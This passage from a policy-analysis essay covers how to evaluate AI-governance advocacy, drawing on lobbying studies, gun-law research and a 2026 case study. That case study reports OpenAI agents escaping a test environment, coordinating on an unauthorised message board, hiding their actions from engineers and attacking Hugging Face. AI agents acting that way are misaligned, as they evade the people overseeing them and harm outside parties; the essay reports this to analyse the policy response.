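Relying on clicks could even lead an advocate to the wrong offices. A group might brief the 50 offices that respond most eagerly to its emails, but those offices may be eager because they have little power and plenty of time. An emergency bill might then go through two committees on which none of those offices' members sit.

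A better experiment would choose offices at random for briefings and then, after a crisis, record which organisations each office called. But rare outcomes require large samples. If 5% of offices would call the group without a briefing and briefings raised this to 8%, researchers would need about 1,060 offices in each half of the experiment for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. Congress has 535 voting members, so an experiment on all their offices could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 12%, but not a smaller one that might still be valuable.

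State legislatures have enough offices for such a study, and Schiff and Schiff have already randomly assigned thousands of them. Researchers could check which of those offices later introduced AI bills, but one email from 2021 is unlikely to have had a detectable effect after five years of news about AI, and many of the legislators have since left office.

### The fate of 98 lobbying issues

Experiments can show whether a briefing changes a legislator's position, but evaluators also need to know how often policy changes at all. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the best source. It followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each.

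The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They sampled organisations from official lobbying reports, which gave the most active ones the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with, however obscure. The sample therefore included both trade with China and the rates paid to clinical social workers for treating nursing home patients. The selection of issues did not depend on whether anyone had won.

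Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four years. Over the four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones, which fits Baumgartner's theory that policy goes through long quiet periods and short bursts of change.

An evaluator can use these figures as a rough standard of comparison. A group that wants a new law and has nothing to show after four years is typical. Existing laws usually survive anyway, so successfully defending one is also a common result. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the current policy was one of the best single predictors of success.

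The first two years also seem to have been atypical. About three in ten issues changed in that time, but only around one in seven of the rest changed in the next two years. The researchers had picked issues that someone was working on that week, so many were probably close to a decision. A group waiting for its first opportunity should expect a lower rate than 40% in four years.

Most campaigns were long. On about two-thirds of the issues, advocates had been active at least two years before the study began, and on 62 of the 98 they worked for six years or more. Farm groups that wanted to sell food to Cuba, for example, reintroduced their bill in every Congress after 2001 without coming close to passing it. Because persistence is normal in Washington, it is not evidence that a group is about to win.

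### Money and attention as predictors

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether the side with more resources won. They defined a side as everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together.

| Resource | Share of issues in which the side with more of it got what it wanted | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders and senior department officials as allies | 56% | 55 |
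| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 45% | 31 |

None of these figures differs reliably from 50%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. But the sample of 64 issues is small, and the 95% range for the lobbying expenditure figure is about 40% to 64%, so the data are also consistent with a moderate advantage for the bigger spender.

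The results are similar for issues where one side was far richer. The people who wanted change had a large advantage on 12 issues, and policy changed on five of them (42%), about the same as the average for all 98 issues. Defenders of the existing policy had a large advantage on seven issues, and policy changed on only one. That rate is lower, but if the true rate of change were 40%, seven issues would produce one change or none about 16% of the time.

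The main explanation for these weak results is that opponents respond to each other. In the dispute over trade with China, the organisation that managed votes for House Democrats worked hard against the trade deal, while the White House, three former presidents and most of the business lobby supported it. Rich companies also often allied with citizens' groups that had little money, so they won or lost together. As in the earlier hypothetical example where both sides prepare, a group's resources could bring no visible benefit even though the group would do much worse without them.

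The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on each side may cancel out while a few established groups at the top still influence which policies governments adopt. Baumgartner and colleagues make the related point that existing policy may already reflect what powerful groups won years ago. AI companies may benefit in this way even if they never win another vote, because current American policy leaves them largely free to develop their systems.

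Committee leaders and senior officials were the most useful allies. Sides with more of them tended to do better on three of the four outcome measures, although the link was weak. This modestly supports the idea that a group should seek a sponsor on the relevant committee before a crisis. The study's resource measures did not include whether a side had a usable bill ready, so the study cannot test whether having one helps.

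Its findings on attention are less encouraging for groups that rely on a crisis. Baumgartner and colleagues combined media and government attention into an index and compared it with policy change. The correlation was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Public attention seemed to bring in opponents as well as supporters. Policy did change significantly on four of the most prominent issues, but three were major presidential initiatives, which the press would have covered anyway.

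The study shows that an issue can be in the news for a long time without getting any closer to a decision. This does not refute Kingdon, because most of the 98 issues never had anything like a disaster and the study was not designed to isolate the few weeks after one.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) studied a large number of real crises by examining what happened to American state gun laws after mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as a single incident with at least four deaths, and excluded killings within families and those connected with gangs, drugs or other crimes. Because nobody can predict which state will have a shooting in a given year, comparing states with and without one comes fairly close to an experiment.

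UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* reports that state legislators introduced more than 20,000 gun bills in this period and passed almost 3,200. Mass shootings opened policy windows in which Republican-controlled legislatures considered 50% more gun bills than in other years and Democratic-controlled ones considered 11% more.

The laws that passed were often the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted. In the year after a shooting, Republican legislatures enacted 120% more laws that made it easier to buy, own or carry guns. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed. The average state enacted only about two and a half gun laws of any kind a year, so a 120% rise probably meant one or two extra laws loosening gun rules.

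Luca and colleagues suggest that the Republican Party "owned" the issue because gun rights were part of its identity in a way that gun control was not for Democrats. This supports the multiple streams framework's prediction that politicians are more receptive to ideas their party owns. It also fits the simpler explanation that a crisis gives whoever is in power a chance to do what they already wanted.

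The study did not measure preparation, so it cannot separate these explanations from a third, that gun-rights groups had more bills ready. Events after 2014 are consistent with the third. Gun-control campaigners became better organised and richer after Sandy Hook, and a new group, Everytown for Gun Safety, helped to elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia that required background checks on all gun sales. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, more than a dozen states passed 179 gun-control measures. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened controls and 14 that loosened them. Poliquin expects campaigners to be "ready to promote specific policies" after future incidents, which they were less able to do after earlier ones.

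Florida's Republican legislature responded with a law that allowed some school staff to carry guns, but also raised the minimum age for buying a rifle and let courts remove guns from dangerous people. A prepared campaign may thus get something from a legislature that mostly disagrees with it. But Everytown succeeded in Virginia by changing who held power, and few AI governance groups have the money or legal status to do that.

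An AI group should therefore prepare for a crisis under an unfriendly government as well as a friendly one. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for instance, a legislature that wanted faster AI development might use the emergency to give developers legal protection. A group that had prepared only its own bill would not be ready to respond. It would also need objections to the likely bad proposals, amendments that would limit the damage, and allies in the governing party.

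### How long a narrow win lasts

The value of a law depends on how long it makes a difference. Many funders who estimate the effects of advocacy assume that a win brings a policy forward by about five years, on the theory that someone else would have won it eventually. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this assumption by following more than 800 state policies that had narrowly passed or failed in American referendums since 1900.

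The method, called regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, and chance may determine which becomes law. If their later histories differ, the result of the vote is probably the reason. Freitas-Groff used referendums within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold.

A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. Freitas-Groff argues that the gap persists because people lose interest in an issue after the vote, so nobody takes the trouble to repeal policies that passed or revive those that failed. There was little evidence that voters changed their minds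 or that passing a policy increased support for it.

A gap of about 40 percentage points over 100 years means that a narrow win produces at least 40 extra years of the policy, on average. In the first invented example, preparation raised the chance of a win over five years from 8.2% to 16.4%. Suppose that a good law is worth one unit of benefit a year:

- with five extra years, preparation is worth 0.082 × 5 = 0.41 units
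- with 40 extra years, it is worth 0.082 × 40 = 3.3 units

A funder who assumed five years might wrongly reject a group that usually fails. A single win in a rare policy window could justify decades of preparation.

Bad laws last too, so a law that does one unit of harm a year does five units in total on the first assumption and 40 on the second. This makes Muehlhauser's worry about sign uncertainty more serious. Suppose a draft law has a 70% chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 30% chance of doing one unit of harm, for an expected value of 0.4 units a year. If another year of work reduced the chance of harm to 20%, the expected value would rise to 0.6. For each law that passed, the extra work would add eight units of expected value over 40 years, compared with one unit over five years. This is a strong reason to find the faults in a proposal before a crisis, while there is time.

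There are reasons to expect AI laws not to last as long as these referendums. Freitas-Groff found that policies that attracted more interest persisted less, and interest in AI is unlikely to fade soon. Persistence also differed for policies that legislators could negotiate over. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, so a win there may add less than it seems to.

A law can also stop mattering while it is still in force. Rules that apply to AI models above a certain amount of training computation could become useless if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less. Freitas-Groff accepts that very advanced AI might make all such estimates wrong. An estimate of 40 years is probably much too long for an AI law, but five years may be too short for one that creates an agency or a legal duty that later governments build on.

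Legislators can limit the harm from a mistake by giving a law an expiry date, as Congress did with parts of the PATRIOT Act. If Freitas-Groff is right that bad policies survive because everyone has stopped thinking about them, a compulsory vote after five years would help by renewing attention to them. It would also put good laws at risk, and their supporters would have to keep enough staff and allies to defend them.

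## AI policy after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Americans learned that AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. AI governance groups had spent years preparing for an incident like this, and two members of Congress had already published a draft law on advanced AI. By early December, six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, but Congress had not passed a law.

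### Interviewing advocates after a policy window

Evaluators can study a period like this with an intense-period debrief, an interview or group discussion with advocates soon after a policy window or another burst of activity. The evaluation firm Innovation Network developed this method in spring 2006 while studying the Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform, an alliance that included immigrant groups, religious groups and unions. The coalition wanted Congress to offer immigrants without legal status a path to citizenship. A bipartisan Senate compromise had opened a policy window, and hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating in American cities.

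The evaluators thought it out of the question to interview the coalition's leaders in the middle of this. As Coffman and Reed explain, the evaluators therefore had gaps in their data, especially about the coalition's dealings with policymakers and their staff. They filled those gaps by talking to the leaders shortly afterwards. The sample questions cover five subjects:

1. What events started the intense period?
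2. How did the organisation decide on its response, who was responsible, and how did partners hear of the decision?
3. Which parts of the response worked well, and which could have been better?
4. What was the outcome, and was it good or bad?
5. What did the advocates learn that might change their strategy?

The fourth question is harder than it looks because interviews held early, while memories are fresh, may miss the result. In May 2006 the Senate passed an immigration bill that included a path to citizenship, so an advocate might have reported a success that June. But the House never voted on it, and in October President Bush signed a law authorising about 700 miles of fencing on the Mexican border. This is a good reason to hold a second round of interviews some months later.

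The people closest to the decision-makers know the most about what happened in private, but they also have the most reason to exaggerate their own part. An evaluator can limit this by interviewing them separately before any group discussion and asking for dated emails and drafts.

No AI governance group appears to have published a debrief of its work in 2026. Public documents are enough to answer the first and fourth questions fairly well, but they contain much less about how the groups made their decisions.

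### What set off the period

Carson (2026) outlines the main incident in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*. Between May and July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get out of their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and tried to hide what they had done from OpenAI's engineers. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

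Carson runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and was arguing for new rules. But OpenAI published its own technical report, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published another, so the basic facts do not depend on an advocate's account.

Nobody had to prove that AI was involved in the incident, which writers on warning shots had predicted would be difficult. But the incident killed no one and, unlike the Colonial Pipeline attack, had no effect that most Americans noticed in their own lives.

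In early September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that the company was losing control of its technology, and Anthropic disclosed that people had tried to use its models to develop biological weapons. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* that these events increased the pressure on Washington, although there was little agreement on how to control AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development of the most advanced systems, citing the OpenAI incident as one reason.

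The period therefore had at least two peaks, about seven weeks apart. A group that was ready in July might have been short-staffed by September. An evaluator who asked only about "the incident" would miss this.

### How legislators and companies responded

Much of the legislative work began before the incident. On 2 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, completed a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft's main rules for the most advanced models covered transparency, serious-incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A separate House bill of 25 June would have required developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report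 Dangerous Activity* (2026).

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the draft's safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. In the launch statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, sponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The sponsors had been revising the bill for seven weeks, although her remark makes it look like a response to the incident.

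The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their duties would increase with their revenue and spending on AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the main duties. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, undergo an annual audit and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest would also have to hire a private verifier, licensed by that official, to assess their safety measures continuously. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The developer could challenge the order in court.

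The July escape would probably have counted as a reportable incident, because the bill's definition includes loss of control. The clause on deceptive models fits less well, since it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing AI systems because of the incident. The sponsors probably did not write the bill in response to the escape, or they would have included such rules from the start.

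Other proposals followed the incident more directly. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, another House bill appeared that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

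By mid-September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had joined Amodei in calling for more government oversight. President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response, as did some Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation into OpenAI.

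Several Senate proposals differed on who should have the power to stop a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" that companies would control.

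Kennedy thought this was the only bill with a chance in the near term. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (16 September 2026) that the window before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven AI bills that had got through committee had reached the House floor.

### The White House accord

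On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan that continued the government's reliance on self-regulation. At the same event, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled.

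The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it was to have minimum standards for those controls. It would also aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

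| | Accord and its deadlines | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |
| Outside audits | Companies hire an auditor, with no date for finishing an audit | Yearly audits for large developers, with an edited report made public |
| Serious incidents | No reporting deadline | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department |
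| Stopping a dangerous model | No government power | Temporary orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| State AI laws | No effect | Overrides state laws on the same subjects |
| Position | In force as a promise | LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September |

Evaluators holding a debrief in October would have found promises without dates. By December there were dates, but no audits had been completed. An advocate could fairly call the accord progress, because companies that hire auditors may find it harder to refuse a compulsory audit later. But Kingdon's warning that officials may lose interest after a small step also applies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, which would support the advocate's view.

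### Who had proposed the measures before July

None of the main measures was new. The table lists examples of earlier proposals, not every one.

| Measure | Public before July 2026 | Federal result by early December | Evidence linking the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | California's SB 1047, OpenAI's federal plan, the Obernolte–Trahan draft | Voluntary promise in the accord | Similar ideas, but too many possible sources |
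| Incident reporting | California's SB 53, the Obernolte–Trahan draft | In the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed | Strong for the bill's text |
| Shutdown | SB 1047 | Several bills, none passed | The timing points to the July incident, but nothing public shows whose text the authors used |
| Pacing | The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, a draft treaty | None | None |
| Internal safety controls | Companies' own safety plans, SB 53 | Voluntary promise in the accord | Companies already had similar policies |

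The clearest link is between SB 53, which California passed in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act. Both define a catastrophe as more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least about $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both list the same three ways a model might contribute: helping someone build a weapon, evading human control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

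Drafters working independently would be very unlikely to list those crimes in the same order. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% chance that SB 53 shaped the federal bill, and thinks such a match is 80% likely if it did and 2% likely if it did not. The match raises the estimate to about 94%. The summary of the federal bill also lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as closely related, so the bill's drafters certainly knew of them. They may have copied the wording from one of the later state laws, but it would still have come from California originally.

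This is good evidence that state advocacy contributed to a federal bill. Encode and other outside groups had sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed bill that led to SB 53. An evaluator who looked only at federal advocacy would have missed several years of these groups' work.

Another distinctive feature of the FRONTIER Act is its use of licensed private verifiers. In 2025, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported SB 813, a California bill that would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act for its similar scheme. Fathom probably helped make the idea familiar, but proving that it influenced the federal draft would require emails or interviews with the staff who wrote it.

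Nobody can trace the accord's promise of audits to one source. SB 1047 included a requirement for yearly audits in 2024. OpenAI, which later signed the accord, proposed third-party audits in June as part of a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the requirements in OpenAI's plan depended on steps the company had not spelled out. In mid-September, Amodei and Altman agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access to their companies, similar to what employees have. The White House may have asked for what the companies were already offering, and advocates may have persuaded the companies to offer it.

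The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders resemble the temporary restrictions that Wilkinson and colleagues proposed. Many emergency laws impose temporary restrictions, so the similarity is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the Act.

Supporters of a slowdown also had a complete draft of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which researchers had published in November 2025. After the incidents, the heads of leading AI companies supported some kind of slowdown, which few people would have predicted in 2023. But no government took up the draft agreement. Having it ready was not enough, because the US government did not want to halt the development of superintelligence.

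### What advocates say their preparation achieved

*What They're Saying*, a page of reactions to the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, provides some of the best public evidence of influence. According to Trahan's staff, seven weeks of comments led the sponsors to narrow the bill's limits on state law and strengthen its rules on audits and reporting. Encode, Secure AI Now and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) all said the sponsors had listened to feedback. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society in the launch statement.

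These statements are weak evidence that the feedback influenced the draft. Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, and a group that hopes to influence the next draft has good reason to be polite about this one. Suppose a group had a 90% chance of praising the sponsors for listening if its feedback had mattered, and a 60% chance if it had not. Its praise would then raise the estimated chance that the feedback mattered from 50% to only 60%.

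Changes in a bill's text are better evidence of the groups' influence. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would override state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, leaving many other AI laws in place. If a change like this was 80% likely with the groups' influence and 30% likely without it, the estimated probability that they had influence would rise from 60% to 80%.

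The 30% allows for other people who disliked the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican, calling the overriding of state AI laws a "non-starter". The sponsors may have narrowed the bill to win votes like Roy's, regardless of what the safety groups thought. The change was also only a partial gain for the groups, because the official summary gives no end date for the new limits on state laws, while the draft's broader ban would have expired after three years.

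AVERI still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, and Encode said that important issues remained. These unmet requests are useful to an evaluator. A group that keeps a dated list of everything it asked for, including the requests that failed, can compare the list with each version of the bill. That comparison is much harder to exaggerate than a general claim that the sponsors listened.

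According to a note added to the runbook memo after the OpenAI incident, some people had found planning based on the memo "very helpful" for their response. This suggests that runbooks are practical, which nobody had shown before. However, the remark is second-hand and does not name the groups or describe what they did differently. A debrief could collect each group's plan as it stood on 1 July and ask which tasks staff carried out in the first week and whether any official acted on that work. It should also include groups that had no plan, because they may have responded just as quickly.

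Advocates have a documented contribution to a bill that has not passed, but so far there is no public evidence that they shaped the White House accord, the main measure the government adopted. No official has credited an outside group with the accord's terms, and the people photographed around the table were company leaders and members of the government. Advocates may have influenced it privately.

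### Whether this was a policy window

A problem window opened under Herweg and colleagues' definition. Legislators cited an observable event as a reason to act, and new bills followed within days. The number of bills is weaker evidence, because Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counts dozens in both chambers, including some meant to help the industry grow.

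However, not all the streams were ready. The problem was visible and several proposals existed, but the president opposed binding limits, and his party controlled Congress. The FRONTIER Act did not get a vote, even though it would have scored well on a readiness scale. It had a complete text, sponsors from both parties and supporters who could explain it, and its two leading sponsors sat on the main committee responsible for it.

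The first four of the strategy's six links were in place. The crisis came while governments could still respond, many legislators saw it as an AI problem, at least some advocates had access to the people writing a bill, and the proposal was usable. The strategy failed at the fifth link, when the government chose a voluntary code over a law. The sixth link, whether a policy lasts, does not yet apply to the FRONTIER Act. The first evidence of whether the accord will last will be whether the companies meet its deadlines.

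The opportunity was better for people whose aims matched the White House's. Officials who favoured self-regulation got an agreement in less than ten weeks, and the companies got an event at which the president also supported more data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Others tried to attach older ideas to the new debate, which Kingdon would have recognised as solutions looking for a problem. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that an attempt to exempt AI companies from parts of competition law took on new significance in September.

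People who discussed the runbook memo disagreed about how large the opportunity was. One thought the moment for action might already have come. Another replied that a real opening would look more like the aftermath of Pearl Harbor or Sputnik, when the country was willing to spend on a huge scale. The second view fits the evidence better, since AI was rarely the main issue in the election campaign that followed. But a group should not wait for a crisis that large before using its plan. Drafters improved the FRONTIER Act in the weeks before the incident, and advocates who had saved their comments for a larger crisis would have missed the chance to influence it.

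### Why the result was voluntary

The White House favoured voluntary measures before the incidents. An executive order in early June relied on them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The July escape therefore cannot have caused this preference, though it probably led the government to apply the same approach to audits and internal controls. The president's opposition also helps explain what happened in Congress, where the Speaker was unlikely to hold a vote the White House did not want.

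Company interests are a complicated explanation for the voluntary accord, because companies also had reasons to want a law. The accord let them choose their own auditors and cost less than a law with fines of $1 million a day. But several chief executives had publicly asked for more oversight than the president was willing to provide, and many in the industry wanted Congress to override state laws, which a voluntary accord cannot do. The companies may have asked for regulation in public because they expected to be refused, or they may have sincerely wanted a law and accepted the accord as the best offer. Records of what their lobbyists told congressional staff in September would help show which is true.

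The election left legislators little time and made cooperation between the parties harder. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress passed the bank rescue in October 2008, about a month before a presidential election, when share prices were collapsing and legislators could see the harm delay was doing. In 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters that Congress never acts without a "holy heck moment", and most of his colleagues evidently did not see the OpenAI incident as one.

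Supporters of a law also disagreed among themselves about state laws and about whether the government or the companies should control a shutdown. According to Kingdon, specialists need years to settle such disputes. The first version of the FRONTIER Act was less than two months old when the crisis began, though some of its language was older.

Presidential opposition is the best single explanation for the voluntary accord, because it came first and the president decided what the White House would sign. It is a weaker explanation for why talks between the parties stalled in the Senate, because they stalled before there was a bill for him to reject.

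The next Congress should help distinguish between these explanations. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that this could lead to a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it and find out which allies remain. If the main obstacle was the White House, a bill might now pass both chambers and be vetoed, but if it was the argument over state laws, bipartisan Senate talks may stall again whoever is in charge.

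## How funders decide which advocates to back

Advocacy groups have salaries to pay, so funders have to decide now which of them should get another grant, without waiting to learn from the next Congress why the bills of 2026 stalled.

In 2011 Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that no formula could decide which advocates to back. They described evaluation as "trained judgment" and compared a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who reads official reports, talks to insiders of varying honesty and learns something even from those who lie.

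### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars and worked out the outline of a law well in advance, and Congress passed one in 2010. Supporters of cap and trade, a scheme that limits greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade permits, had a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and several large businesses on their side, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, an evaluator would learn very little from studying the winners.

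Copying a successful tactic may not work, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everyone did it. Interim goals can also mislead, since a small early win may alert opponents or exhaust the campaigners. Teles and Schmitt therefore care less about whether a group follows its plan than about its "strategic capacity", its ability to notice political changes, understand its opponents and alter its tactics.

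"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" recommends that funders judge whole organisations and count the benefits those organisations bring to other groups. For example, a magazine may be helping its movement by training young writers who then leave for better-known employers. The paper also advises funders to spread their money across many organisations, strategies and even issues, and to accept many failures. They should judge all their grants together over the longest period they can, because some victories do not last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous but gradually unravelled, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition.

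All this depends on good judges. Teles and Schmitt recommend that grant officers stay close to politics and read their grantees' work, as many conservative foundations did. They say results have repeatedly vindicated those foundations, but they do not count foundations that worked the same way and achieved little.

### The evaluators' replies

Professional evaluators soon responded in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Coffman and Tanya Beer, who ran the Center for Evaluation Innovation, pointed out that the essay ignored a decade of work on these problems. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy said her organisation already assessed sets of advocacy groups over five-year periods. David Devlin-Foltz conceded that evaluators can rarely say precisely who caused a change, but thought they could help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong.

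Teles and Schmitt singled out the Harvard Family Research Project's 2009 advocacy evaluation worksheet, in which they counted 43 items. They argued that an evaluator who picks items from such a list is using judgement and should admit it. They also thought the new evaluation tools neglected the forces opposing advocates.

Choosing the items takes judgement, but a funder who writes the choice down at the start can later discover that it was a poor one. People easily misremember judgements they never recorded. The complaint about opponents is stronger. The Alliance for Justice questionnaire, for example, measures a group's own abilities, so it would give the same score whether or not the group's opponents had a rival bill ready.

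In *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles and Schmitt looked back on their essay. Teles said they had meant it to protect advocates from funders' unreasonable demands, and both thought the field had since absorbed much of the argument. Teles still favours measurements that help an organisation improve, but worries that they become an audit once a donor starts looking at them.

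Teles also compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, from the point of view of the person holding the gun. Preparation is the bullet, which matters a great deal if its moment comes, but in Teles's words, "you can't evaluate this". This overstates the problem, because an evaluator can check beforehand whether a group has a bill, a sponsor and a rehearsed plan, for example with a readiness scale. It is harder to know when the moment will come and how much the preparation will then help.

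### The Center for AI Policy

The main AI safety funders already rely heavily on judgement, and one applicant they turned down, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), thinks they judge badly. CAIP lobbied Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small new government office to check them. Its staff of at most ten held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years. It ran out of money and closed in mid-2025.

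Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, set out the case against the funders in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from that year. The series concerns five funders: Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.

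Green-Lowe first argues that these funders use no written scoring rubric, meaning a list of criteria with points for each. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Their rubric gave a rehousing programme up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything the counties could not count, and everyone could see the results. The refusals CAIP received contained no scores. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and Longview said only that it knew of more good opportunities than its donors could fund.

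The second charge concerns the funders' staff. Green-Lowe reviewed public profiles and found nobody working on AI grants who had made grants outside effective altruism. Green-Lowe also counted one clear expert in political advocacy, five close calls at half credit and ten people with minor experience at 15% credit, for a total equivalent to five experts. The same method gave the equivalent of 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocate. This ratio depends heavily on the five close calls. It would be about 2 to 1 if all five were advocates and nearly 9 to 1 if all five were researchers.

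Green-Lowe suspects that this is why the field has so many researchers. Working mainly from organisations' websites, Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The count excludes CAIP's own staff, who would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1, and a research group of 22 people, who would have raised it. Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, but offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it, and said anyone could rebuild it from public information. The count covers jobs instead of grants, so it is only indirect evidence of what the funders chose.

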